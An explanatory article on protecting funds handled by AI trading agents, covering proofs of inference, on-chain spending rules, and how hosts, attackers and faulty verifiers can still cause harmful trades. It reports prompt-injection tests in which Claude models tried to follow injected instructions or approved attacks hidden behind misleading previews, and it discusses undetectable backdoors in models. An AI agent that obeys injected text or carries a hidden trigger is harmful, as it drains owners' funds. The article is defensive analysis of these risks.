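Without a common standard, every developer has to connect their vault to each proof system separately. *ERC-7992* (Aryaethn, 2025) proposes two interfaces to solve this.

To record a model in the registry, a developer calls `registerModel` with hashes of the weights and architecture, the arithmetic circuit and the *verifying key*, which is the data needed to check proofs about this computation. The developer also names the proof system. The registry returns a number that identifies the model.

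The verifier has one main function, `verifyInference(modelId, inputCommitment, output, proof)`. It looks up the model, checks the proof and cancels the transaction if anything doesn't match. A vault can call this function before acting on the output.

The vault in the pseudocode still has to handle much of the checking itself. ERC-7992 has no separate fields for an expiry time or a network. It advises developers to include a one-time number in the input commitment to prevent replays, and it leaves the vault to define what the output means. An implementation may let a model's owner change the hashes registered under the model's number, so a vault that stores only that number could accept a different model. Aryaethn advises storing the hashes in the contract too.

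The sample code's placeholder verifier returns "true" for every proof, so a developer who copied the code without replacing the verifier would create a vault that accepts any decision.

ERC-7992 was still a draft in March 2026. *Universal AI Inference Verification Registry*, a broader proposal written in response, objects that ERC-7992 handles only zero-knowledge proofs. It offers one interface for proofs, trusted hardware, re-execution and signatures from several parties. According to the discussion of *ERC-8274*, the proposal now has that official number. It initially left open what the function should return during a challenge period. If the function returned "false", a vault couldn't distinguish a forged decision from one still open to challenge.

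### Getting a large proof onto a blockchain

A FlashProve proof is too large and too slow to check on Ethereum itself. It is about 19 MB, and common Ethereum software doesn't pass on ordinary transactions larger than 128 KB. It would also exceed the limit on *gas*, the unit Ethereum uses to calculate fees. At the basic rate set in 2019, 16 gas for most bytes of data, 19 MB needs about 304 million gas, but an upgrade in December 2025 capped a single transaction at about 16.8 million. Every computer that validates the blockchain would also have to repeat the check, which takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, longer than the 12 seconds between blocks.

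A second proof can replace the large one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so someone can prove that they did it correctly:

1. The provider creates the large proof that the committed model gives this output on this input.
2. A prover runs the ordinary verifier on the large proof and creates a small proof that the verifier accepted it for this model, input and output.
3. The contract checks only the small proof.

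Groth16, a proof system that blockchain projects often use for the last step, produces proofs of about 256 bytes. The host can create this small proof itself, because it can't make a valid one without a large proof that passes. The chance of a successful forgery is at most the sum of the chances of forging a proof in each system. However, Groth16 requires a setup with secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. Making the small proof also takes time, because it has to cover every hash and sum in the check of the large one.

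*ERC-8150*, another proposed standard, estimates that checking a Groth16 proof uses 200,000 to 500,000 gas. *Werracle* (2026), which promotes an alternative without such proofs, gives 250,000 to 500,000 gas, or about $10 to $25. The dollar cost depends on the price of gas. With ETH at $2,500, a check that uses 500,000 gas costs $1.25 if each unit of gas costs one billionth of an ETH, and $37.50 if each costs thirty billionths. Even the higher fee is small for a $19,000 sale, but it would rule out proofs for payments of a few dollars.

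Aryaethn suggests checking the large proof outside the blockchain and submitting a short signed attestation instead. A contract can check the signature with little computation, but the owner then has to trust whoever signed the attestation.

### What the x402 design costs

x402 is a protocol that lets a program pay for each request to a web service. The buyer pays and the server responds, but nothing forces the server to respond correctly. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a design from August 2026, makes payment for a model call depend on a proof:

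1. The provider quotes a price and names the model's verifying key and a commitment to the input.
2. The client signs a payment authorisation. Its one-time number depends on all the details of the request, so a relay can't alter any of them.
3. The provider returns the answer in less than a second and begins working on a proof.
4. A single transaction checks the proof, pays the provider and publishes the output.
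5. If no valid proof arrives by the deadline, the client can take the money back.

In the developer's tests on Base Sepolia, a test network, opening and settling one payment took about 970,000 gas. Depositing money in a shared channel in advance and checking eight proofs together reduced this by about 84%, to roughly 155,000 gas per request. Once the proofs are batched, opening the escrow costs more than checking them, so the shared channel saves more than combining further proofs would. The developer later reported a cost of about $0.018 per request and proving times of 2 to 22 seconds, depending on the size of the model.

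These figures are for very small models. The tested model is described only as a small circuit, with no parameter count. The design's stated practical limit on ordinary hardware is in the low tens of millions of parameters, so even GPT-2, with 124 million, would be too large. A model within that limit could score a loan or classify a price movement as "sell" or "hold", but it couldn't read several news articles and weigh them against the owner's instructions.

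The proof also protects a different payment from the one in the ETH sale. It determines whether the provider gets a fee that both sides agreed on beforehand, and the model's output doesn't determine the amount or the recipient. A vault would need the extra steps in the pseudocode to control an agent's trades.

For a while, the developer's deployed verifier for batched proofs came from an older verifying key than the published one. Anyone can now check in 0.28 seconds, without the weights, that the deployed code matches the published key. Checking that the key belongs to the advertised model does require the weights, so for a closed model, outsiders can confirm which computation the contract accepts but not that it is the advertised model.

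### Spending rules

A vault can instead restrict what any transaction may do, without checking the model. Ethereum's *ERC-8196*, a proposed standard for agents' wallets, includes a maximum value per transaction, a list of permitted contracts, an expiry date and an optional daily limit. Grim Labs' *MindVault* (2026) describes a vault for trading agents that has similar restrictions and keeps private keys away from the agent.

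Such a rule, for example a limit of 10 ETH a day, holds whether the host changed the price, an attacker planted a false memory, a relay rewrote the answer or the model made a mistake. A proof of inference would not catch the model's mistake or a successful prompt injection, so one injection could empty a vault that required a proof but had no limits. The contract can check such rules in a fraction of a second, and they also work with closed models whose providers offer no proofs.

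The rules must be in the contract or on a machine that the host doesn't control. The optional daily limit also matters, because without it a host allowed to send 10 ETH per transaction can send another 10 ETH a minute later.

### Proof-Gated Signing

Fixed lists of permitted contracts and recipients can't show whether a trade is bad. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) adds a guard, a program that holds the signing key and checks each transaction's effects. The system's proofs are about the transaction's effects on the wallet, not about the model.

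The guard first runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records how the wallet's balances change. It then tests two main conditions:

*L* ≤ *sV* + *f*  and  *L*(earlier) + *L* ≤ *W*

*L* is the value the wallet loses without getting anything in return or paying an approved recipient. *V* is the total value that leaves the wallet, apart from approved payments. In the experiments, Ghosh set *s* to 3%, *f* to $25 and *W*, the budget for a session, to $5,000. Other rules forbid changing ownership or giving strangers lasting permission to spend the wallet's tokens.

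Suppose ETH costs $1,900 and the test run exchanges 10 ETH for 18,950 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The loss is $50, and the first condition allows $595. The guard also accounts for every price within 0.5% of these prices. In the worst case, ETH is worth $1,909.50 and USDC is worth $0.995, so the loss is about $240.

The guard then requires the real transaction to deliver at least 99% of the expected amount, which is 18,760.50 USDC. A *solver*, a program that searches for counterexamples to mathematical statements, confirms that any result meeting this condition also satisfies the rules. If only the minimum arrives, the worst-case loss is about $428, below the $598 limit at those prices. The wallet contract records its balances, carries out the sale and compares the new balances with the old ones. If too little USDC has arrived, it cancels the whole transaction.

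Checking again at the end matters because the blockchain can change after the test run, a problem Ghosh calls *state drift*. For example, someone may trade just ahead of the sale and worsen its price, or the owner of an exchange contract may replace its code.

Ghosh tested the system on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful:

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Harmless scenarios passed | Value lost |
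|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Fixed list of permitted actions | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Test run and rules, without conditions on the real transaction | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The version without conditions on the real transaction missed all 50 scenarios with state drift, while the full system prevented all of them. In ten of these scenarios, the attacker read the conditions in the pending transaction but found no profitable way to trade within them. The checks added a median of 41,100 gas, or about $1 at ten billionths of an ETH per unit of gas, and the guard took about 0.16 seconds per decision.

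The percentages show which attacks each defence can stop, but they shouldn't be read as a forecast, because Ghosh designed both the defence and the attacks. An independent audit found a serious mistake in the first version, which counted the amount the agent meant to pay even if the token's owner diverted part of it as a fee.

Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which a language model operated the wallet. Claude Opus and Claude Haiku each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained a prompt injection. Both ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange. Haiku tried to follow two other injections, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked both attempts before they reached the guard. Both models proposed sending money to a fake *bridge*, a service that moves funds to another blockchain. The guard refused because nothing came back to the wallet. It would have refused a real bridge for the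 same reason, unless the owner had approved it in advance. The agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them either more careful or less careful.

The system assumes the guard is trustworthy, so on a hostile host the guard would have to run on a separate machine. The wallet in the experiments also has an unguarded function for carrying out transactions, so an attacker who gets the key can bypass every rule.

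### Harmful trades within the limits

The guard would catch the swapped address in the ETH sale, because the wallet would lose $19,000 and receive nothing. It wouldn't catch the false price. If ETH costs $2,400 and the host gives the model a price of $1,900, the wallet sells 10 ETH at a fair price and receives about $24,000. The sale breaks no rule, even though with the true price the model would have output "hold".

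The owner could add a rule that allows sales only below $2,000. This is probably the best solution for an agent that follows a simple threshold, though such an agent hardly needs a language model. If the decision depends on news, past trades and general judgement, nobody can write a rule that gives the right answer in every case, so the rules have to leave the agent some freedom, which a tampering host can also use.

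In nine of the scenarios that Ghosh's system failed to prevent, the attacker proposed 20 to 30 trades, each losing about 1.8%, which is within the 3% limit. The session budget stopped the losses at $4,530 to $4,760. Without a guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. But the budget resets each session. Suppose a host owns the other side of one $19,000 trade a day, each in a new session. The guard applies the 3% rule at the worst prices in its range, so the host could take about $410 per trade, or about $12,300 in 30 days, without reaching the session budget.

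Tighter limits also block harmless transactions. In five simulated sessions of 40 such transactions each, the system refused 17 of the 200. Four of those 17 would have failed anyway, and nine exceeded the budget because ordinary fees and price changes had used it up.

A proof that a transaction complies with a policy is only as useful as the policy. *ERC-8366* would let an owner keep policy limits, such as a maximum price, secret and release funds only after a proof of compliance. *Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts*, the forum discussion of ERC-8354, acknowledges that a policy that permits everything also produces valid proofs. An outsider who can't see the policy therefore can't tell from a valid proof whether the policy restricts anything.

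The two approaches work best together. The owner should set limits first, because they bound the loss from every kind of failure. A proof of inference then makes it harder for the host to choose trades within those limits. The proof is worth adding when a fund leaves large decisions to its agent, or when outside investors need to know that the developer isn't secretly making the decisions.

### Approving a transaction other than the one shown

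In some designs, the owner approves transactions in advance. Under ERC-8150, she reviews and signs a batch, and the agent must prove that the transactions it submits match that batch. According to Cheng and Liang, the whole batch fails if the proof is invalid. This prevents a host from changing the transactions after she signs. It doesn't help if the host shows her the original transactions but gives her altered ones to sign, as happened at Bybit.

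A separate signing device keeps the key off the host and can also show the transaction on its own screen, which the host can't alter. If the device displays the transaction's actual recipient, the owner can detect a swapped address by comparing it with a trusted copy of the intended one. But if the device can't translate the transaction into readable terms and shows only a hash or a long code, she can't tell what she is approving.

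Even a readable address is easy to mistake for another. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix, and many people compare only the first and last few. A graphics card can quickly make the 4.3 billion or so attempts needed, on average, to find an address with the same first four and last four characters. A list of approved recipients in the vault is more reliable because a contract compares every character.

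An accurate display can mislead too. Many wallets preview a transaction by running it in advance and showing what the user will send and receive, but the blockchain may change before the real transaction. In one of Ghosh's attacks, a token charged no fee during the preview and 30% to 90% when the payment went through. A signing device would have shown the correct amount and recipient, but the recipient would still have received far less than that amount.

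Ghosh found that previews can also mislead an AI reviewer. Without a preview, Claude Opus 5.5 approved two of five attacks in which an exchange contract changed its code after the check. When it saw the harmless-looking preview, it approved all five.

If a vault derives each transfer from a proved output, the owner doesn't have to approve every trade, but she still has to approve the vault's initial settings and any changes to them. An attacker who replaces the model commitment on her screen during setup needs to deceive her only once. She should compare the settings on a signing device with values she computed on another machine, and the vault should delay later changes so she has time to cancel them.

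### Which live funds require a proof?

No live fund appears to require a proof of inference before each transfer. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors in September 2026, before the release of FlashProve, and found that none offered such proofs as a product. It attributed this to the amount of computation needed to prove answers from large models.

Aegis Vault, a trading system on the networks 0G and Arbitrum, comes closest to tying a checked decision to the transaction. In its "sealed" mode, first used for a trade in April 2026, the contract requires a signature that covers a hash of the AI's response. It also checks a hash of the trading strategy. The signature shows that somebody with the right key signed the response, and a matching strategy hash shows that the order names the approved strategy. Neither proves that the stated model produced the response, although the developers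 say that together they make it "cryptographically impossible" for the wrong model to run the strategy.

The contract enforces 11 of the system's 15 rules. The program that submits the trades enforces the other four, including the limits on position size and daily losses, so a hostile host can bypass them. Trusted hardware could close part of this gap, but the developers were still asking for access to attested machines. When they relaunched the marketplace in May 2026, it had no vaults.

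Other projects publish evidence but don't appear to make the funds depend on it:

- HackQuest, a site for developer competitions, lists a treasury vault on 0G's main network that stores an audit record for every trade. The agent's registered identity controls access to the vault.
- Arc (2025) describes demonstrations by NovaNet in which agents create a proof before they pay in USDC. In one demonstration, a record on the blockchain links each transfer to a hash of its proof, which gives auditors a trail to follow.
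- Horizen Labs' *x402 MICROPAYMENTS* sells predictions of the ETH price for $0.01, each with a proof that a particular model made it. Buyers pay on a test network before they receive the proof, and what they do with the prediction is up to them.

The x402 escrow does refuse payment without a valid proof, but it has run only on a test network.

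## What tampering can pass even when every check succeeds?

A vault that requires a valid proof can still carry out a sale that the host picked. The proof doesn't show how many other answers the host saw first, or whether somebody wrote part of the request to mislead the model. The proof also can't be relied on if the program that checks it has a fault.

### Running the model until the answer suits

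Suppose a model picks its words partly at random and recommends selling in 2% of runs on a given request. A host that wants the sale can run the model repeatedly and keep the first "sell". The probability of getting at least one in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If each independent run has a 2% chance of giving the answer the host wants, the chance of getting it at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The host needs 35 runs for a better than even chance and 228 for a 99% chance. The model did give the answer the host chose, so a proof of inference, an attestation or a web proof will pass.

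A host can quickly repeat a request to a remote model and show the checker only the answer it prefers. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, a first notarised message to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.46 seconds, so 100 attempts in a row would take about four minutes. The notary can't tell that the host is repeating a request, because it sees neither the text nor which server the host is contacting. It could number the host's sessions, so that a checker who receives only session 73 can ask about the other 72, but the host could claim to have used those for something else.

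The usual remedy is to take the random choices away from the host. The owner can pick a secret seed, publish its hash, and reveal the seed only after the host has committed to the request. Each request then has one valid answer. An owner who doesn't want to be online for every decision can use a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times. Grigor and colleagues suggest Drand, which several independent organisations run together. Both methods require the model's software to use the given seed, so they don't help if a provider draws its own random numbers.

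The seed must also stay unknown until the request is final. The vault in the earlier pseudocode doesn't ensure this, because it derives the seed from the request alone, and a host can predict the price, sequence number and expiry time. Before opening a request, the host can compute the answer the model would give in the next block, and wait if that answer is unfavorable. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the host gets about 300 tries an hour. If each try had a 2% chance of producing a "sell", the host would find one within an hour with a probability of 99.8%. To fix this, `open()` should specify a beacon value that will appear a minute later, and the seed should include that value. Fixed opening times would also stop the host from waiting for a favorable price.

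The host can change the outcome by making small changes to the request, just as it can by trying a new seed. If it can choose the order of five news articles, it has 120 versions of the request. If it also knows the seed, and the results are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one version leads to a sale. The host must therefore commit to the entire request before the beacon value appears, and the contract must accept only one commitment per sequence number.

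If the host has to report every numbered answer, an auditor with the model's weights can also look for a pattern of unlikely answers. If the model recommends a sale in 2% of runs, a single sale doesn't prove tampering, but five in a row would happen by chance only about one time in 300 million.

### Silence, delay and old answers

None of these measures forces the host to submit the model's answer. Once the beacon value is public, the host can run the model, read the answer and decide whether to submit it. If the vault treats silence as "hold", the host can turn any "sell" into a "hold" by not submitting it. Changing the default doesn't prevent this, because the host can still choose between the model's answer and the new default.

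Sequence numbers and deadlines at least let everyone see when a request, such as number 42, opened and got no answer in time. The contract can then take the host's deposit, but this deters silence only if the deposit exceeds what the host gains by staying silent. The contract also can't distinguish a refusal from a crashed computer or an outage at the model provider, so honest hosts will sometimes lose their deposits too.

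A better remedy is to let someone else run the request. If the weights are public and the seed is fixed, the owner or a competing host can run it and submit the same proof. With a closed model, only the provider can run it, so the owner needs a second, independent route to the provider, and the provider can still refuse.

Expiry times limit delay but can't eliminate it. In the earlier example, an order stays valid for ten minutes. If a proof takes almost four minutes, as it can with FlashProve, the host still has about six minutes to watch the price and decide. A shorter expiry time would give the host less time, but more honest proofs would arrive too late.

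A replay reuses an old answer and its proof. If ETH falls to $1,900 again next month, an agent with the same instructions may send the same request, and the old proof will match it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, requires a timestamp with every proof and advises verifiers to reject proofs older than a set maximum age.

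In the draft's format, a zero-knowledge proof covers hashes of the model, the input and the output, but not the time. The agent signs the time in a surrounding record, so a host with the agent's key could put today's date on an old proof. A beacon value inside the request is stronger evidence that the request is recent, because nobody could have known the value before its release. Recording a hash of the answer on a blockchain sets the latest time the answer could have been produced, since it must have existed by then.

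### Genuine text that misleads the model

Web proofs don't stop prompt injection, such as the malicious reply on X. A proof of inference doesn't either, because the hostile text is part of the input *x* in *y* = *f*(*W*, *x*), and *y* is the model's real output for that input. The host can post such text itself on any public page the agent reads.

The host can also mislead the model without writing anything. Out of 20 genuine articles about ETH, it can supply only the three gloomiest, and each will have a valid web proof. The owner can prevent this by fixing the selection rule in advance, for example the five newest items on a named news feed at noon. However, attackers who know the rule will also know where to publish articles that they want the model to read.

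*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to database attacks in the 2000s, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the visitor's text. The same solution doesn't work inside a language model because natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data.

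Filters and special training have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study that attacked twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate with a hundred would have been about 99%, so some attacks seem to fail however often the attacker repeats them. Still, an attacker who can post many pages has a much better chance than 4.7%.

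More recent defences check the model's proposed actions against fixed rules instead of changing the model. One, Progent, reduced the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' tests. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tested one model and one handwritten attack, so a stronger attacker might do better.

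These rules, like a vault's spending rules, can't protect a choice that the owner has left to the model, so a hostile article can still change that choice from "hold" to "sell".

### Genuine prices from a manipulated market

A price can be accurate and still be the result of an attack. Many blockchain exchanges trade from a pool of two currencies and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Take a pool of 100 ETH and 240,000 USDC, where ETH costs $2,400. Ignoring fees, an attack could go like this:

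1. The attacker sells 12.39 ETH to the pool for about $26,460. The pool's price drops to $1,900.
2. The agent reads the price, its model answers "sell", and the vault sells 10 ETH to the pool. The owner gets about $17,450 for ETH worth $24,000 elsewhere.
3. The attacker buys back 12.39 ETH for about $22,090 and keeps a profit of roughly $4,370.

With a typical fee of 0.3% per trade, the attacker would pay only about $150. The agent read the pool's real price and the model answered correctly, so every proof passes.

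Averaging the price over several exchanges and a longer period makes the attack more expensive, because the attacker has to hold the price down while other traders buy the cheap ETH. But an hourly average reacts slowly to a real crash. A minimum sale price tied to other markets would have blocked the $17,450 sale.

This differs from a forged price, which a sound check should reject. White's *Assume it's cooked* describes a forgery on 3 December 2026, when an attacker got the blockchain lending system Hydration to accept a false oracle update that valued a small deposit at billions of dollars. The attacker borrowed against the deposit and took about $2.23 million.

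### Models that decide badly or carry a backdoor

As Basu objected, a proof of inference still passes when the model is wrong. It also passes when somebody has sabotaged the model in training.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that somebody trains into a model, such as answering "sell" whenever a certain rare phrase appears. The weight commitment doesn't help, because the owner committed to weights that already contain the backdoor, and the proof only shows that those weights were used. Testing may not find it either. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing from the outside will reveal.

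An owner can lower the risk by choosing a widely used model from a developer with no stake in her trades, and by checking large sales with a second, unrelated model. The second check doesn't catch errors that both models share.

### A missing rule

A proof system checks that the prover's numbers satisfy a list of equations called *constraints*, which together form the circuit. If a developer forgets one, the prover can choose the affected numbers freely. For example, without the table lookup that exposed the false "sell" in Sable, a host could prove any token it liked, and all the other checks would still pass.

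Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides payments, had a fault of this kind for four years. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) reports that the circuit for its newest private pool accepted false inputs to one multiplication, which would have let anyone who noticed create unlimited coins. The security engineer Taylor Hornby found the fault on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before, and built a working exploit on a private test network. Crypto Valley Journal's *ZEC crash* (2026) reports that leading cryptographers had reviewed the system and missed the fault.

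The developers consider earlier abuse unlikely, but nobody can rule it out, because the pool hides the amounts. Similarly, if proofs hide an agent's inputs and someone later finds a fault in the circuit, outsiders may be unable to tell which past decisions were forged.

The fault can also be in code that the circuit's developer borrowed. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a missing check in a library for OpenVM, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. Without the check, a prover could fake any *pairing* equation, the type that Groth16 verifiers rely on. The core of OpenVM was sound, but a program that used the library to check other proofs could have accepted forgeries. An AI auditor found the fault, people confirmed it, and the developers fixed it.

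### Random numbers the prover can see too early

In the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover gets each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far. If the developer leaves a value out of the hash, the prover can compute the random numbers first and choose that value afterwards. Suppose the verifier's final check, modulo 101, is

37·*v* + 12 = 80

where the random numbers determine 37, 12 and 80, and the prover supplies *v*. If *v* went into the hash, changing it would change all three numbers. If it didn't, the prover simply solves the equation and sends *v* = 81.

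The security company OtterSec found this mistake in six proof systems between September and December 2025. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) shows how a prover could use it to prove false statements, such as that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. Two of the six, Ceno and Expander, check a computation layer by layer, as Sable does. Expander left the public inputs out of the hash. In a proof of inference, the public inputs would include the prompt and the answer, so a host could claim a false answer and adjust other public values until the equation held.

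Each fix took a line or two, and developers had made all six by March 2026. Ordinary tests had missed the mistake because they use an honest prover, and random changes to a proof almost never produce a forgery that passes. OtterSec also blames research papers, which usually describe a live verifier and leave programmers to work out what to hash.

Researchers keep finding related faults. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) describes a verifier that used four values from the proof without comparing them with the commitments in its own key, so an attacker could have created any amount of the DUSK cryptocurrency. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt's Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes another fault later found in Jolt, one of the original six. A missing comparison allowed a prover to join two valid pieces into a false proof.

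A 2025 attack by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov works even when the developer hashes everything. It targets GKR, the layer-by-layer method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The attack uses a circuit that itself computes the verifier's hash function. The circuit can therefore compute the random point the verifier will test, and the prover can claim a false output that agrees with the true one at that point. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov also showed how to build the attack into a circuit that otherwise computes any chosen function correctly.

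An ordinary language model doesn't compute the verifier's hash, so the attack needs a specially made circuit. An owner is at risk if she takes the circuit from her host, but she is probably safe from this attack if she generates it herself from the published model. Developers can also choose a hash function that is too complex for the permitted circuits to compute, but then they have to enforce a limit on the circuits.

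### A skipped setup step

A verifier with correct code can still have a bad key. Groth16, the system that usually produces the small final proof for a blockchain, checks one equation. With ordinary numbers in place of points on an elliptic curve, it looks like this:

*A*·*B* = *α*·*β* + *X*·*γ* + *C*·*δ*

The proof consists of *A*, *B* and *C*. The verifier calculates *X* from the public claim, such as "the model answered 'sell 10 ETH'". The Greek letters are public values in the verification key. A forger can copy *A* = *α* and *B* = *β*, but then needs a *C* that makes the last two terms cancel. Finding it requires knowing the ratio of *γ* to *δ*, which nobody can feasibly work out from the curve points.

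The common tool snarkjs initially sets *γ* and *δ* to the same value, and the developer must run another command to randomise *δ*. If the developer forgets, the ratio is 1, so the forger can set *C* = −*X* and the verifier will accept any claim.

zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* reports that two live projects made this mistake. In February 2026, an attacker emptied a small privacy pool called Veil with 29 forged withdrawals of 0.1 ETH each. Auditors had examined Veil, but Rekt's *Default Settings* notes that their assignment didn't include the verifier contract.

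Days later, two people used the same method on FoomCash, a lottery whose verifier had been useless since its launch. One was a researcher responding to the project's public challenge to break its code, and the other acted for a security company that returned most of the money. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* puts the total at $2.26 million, while zkSecurity had earlier estimated about $1.4 million.

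A vault for an AI agent could fail in this way even if the proof of the model's answer were flawless. Before depositing money, the owner should have someone compare the two values and send a forged proof to the deployed contract. A search of many blockchains after the FoomCash incident found no other active verifier that had this fault and held significant funds, but that result doesn't rule out other setup mistakes. Krishnan and colleagues also advise users to fix the verification key in advance so that nobody can substitute another one later.

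### Proofs of the wrong thing

A contract may verify a proof correctly and then act on data that the proof doesn't cover. This seems to have happened twice in June 2026 to old contracts of Aztec, a privacy project. CoinTurk's *Aztec Connect'teki doğrulama açığı, kapatılan köprüden $2,1 milyonun çekilmesine yol açtı* cites the security company CertiK's explanation that, in the first theft, a function checked only the first part of the submitted data, while the instructions for transferring tokens were in another part.

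Four days later, an attacker emptied a second Aztec contract through its emergency exit. Protos' *Aztec Network hit by second hack this week* (2026) reports that BlockSec traced both thefts to proofs that were only weakly tied to their public inputs. A vault would have the same weakness if it took the recipient's address from outside the proved answer.

| Contract, 2026 | Why it accepted a false claim | Amount taken | What happened next |
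|---|---|---|---|
| Veil, February | Skipped setup step | 2.9 ETH, about $5,000 | The attacker returned it |
| FoomCash, February | Skipped setup step | $2.26 million | $1.84 million came back; the rest went on a bounty and a fee |
| Aztec Connect, June | Transfer instructions outside the checked data | About $2.2 million | Nobody could pause or repair the contract |
| Aztec Private Rollup Bridge, June | Weak link between the proof and its public inputs | About $2.15 million | Nobody could change the contract |

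In spring 2026, zkSecurity had yet to see a malicious theft of more than a million dollars from a live system of this kind. The first came within months, in the Aztec thefts.

A proof can also cover a program that doesn't do what its description says. Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about a quantum circuit without publishing the circuit. *We Beat Google's zero knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the security company Trail of Bits got the same verifier to accept an impossibly efficient circuit. The proof system worked as intended, but the program that read the circuit and counted its operations had bugs, and Trail of Bits proved that this buggy program had run correctly. An agent's proof could fail similarly if the proved program misread the prompt or miscounted the tokens.

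### What formal verification covers

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property. FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to show that the FlashProve protocol is sound. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements their soundness theorem covers.

Most users will run a faster verifier written in C++, which has no such proof. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test, but tests can miss the forgeries that matter, as OtterSec's findings show. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. For a large transfer, an owner could also run the slower Lean verifier.

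The prover has no formal proof of correctness either, but this matters less for tampering because a sound verifier rejects false claims whatever software produced them. A faulty prover could still leak the model's weights or fail to prove true answers.

Verified parts can also fail where they meet unverified ones. *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* (Singh, 2026) reports three bugs in the code that generates random numbers for a system with formally verified circuits. One let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input. For an AI agent, formal verification would have to extend to the vault's parser and the code that compares the proved answer with the transfer. Someone would still have to check that the stated property is the one the owner needs.

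### The cryptographic warnings of December 2026

Some of these systems may now have a weakness that code review can't fix. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, the elliptic curve that Groth16 verifiers on Ethereum normally use, should be treated as insecure. White reports that the researchers explained neither the weakness nor what resources an attack would need. A vault that accepts a small Groth16 proof on this curve should therefore count as unsafe for large sums, even if the large proof behind it is sound. The warning doesn't apply to Sable's proofs, which use hashes and error-correcting codes instead of elliptic curves.

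It is less clear whether signatures are still safe. The foundation said Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are unaffected. But The Block's *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (2026) quotes foundation researcher Justin Drake as saying that the curve behind Ethereum's account signatures is no longer unconditionally safe. He guessed that breaking a key might take about 2⁸⁵ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, and described this as speculation. He considers BLS12-381, the curve behind Drand's random numbers, more exposed. US officials said the recent findings pose no immediate and widespread threat, and nobody has published an attack.

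Tornado Cash, a privacy service that relies on BN254, held about $491 million at the time of the warning, and nobody can change its contracts. A vault should let its owner replace the verifier, after the same delay as any other change to its settings. Because forged proofs could empty the vault during that delay, the owner also needs a separate key that can stop payments immediately but can't send money.
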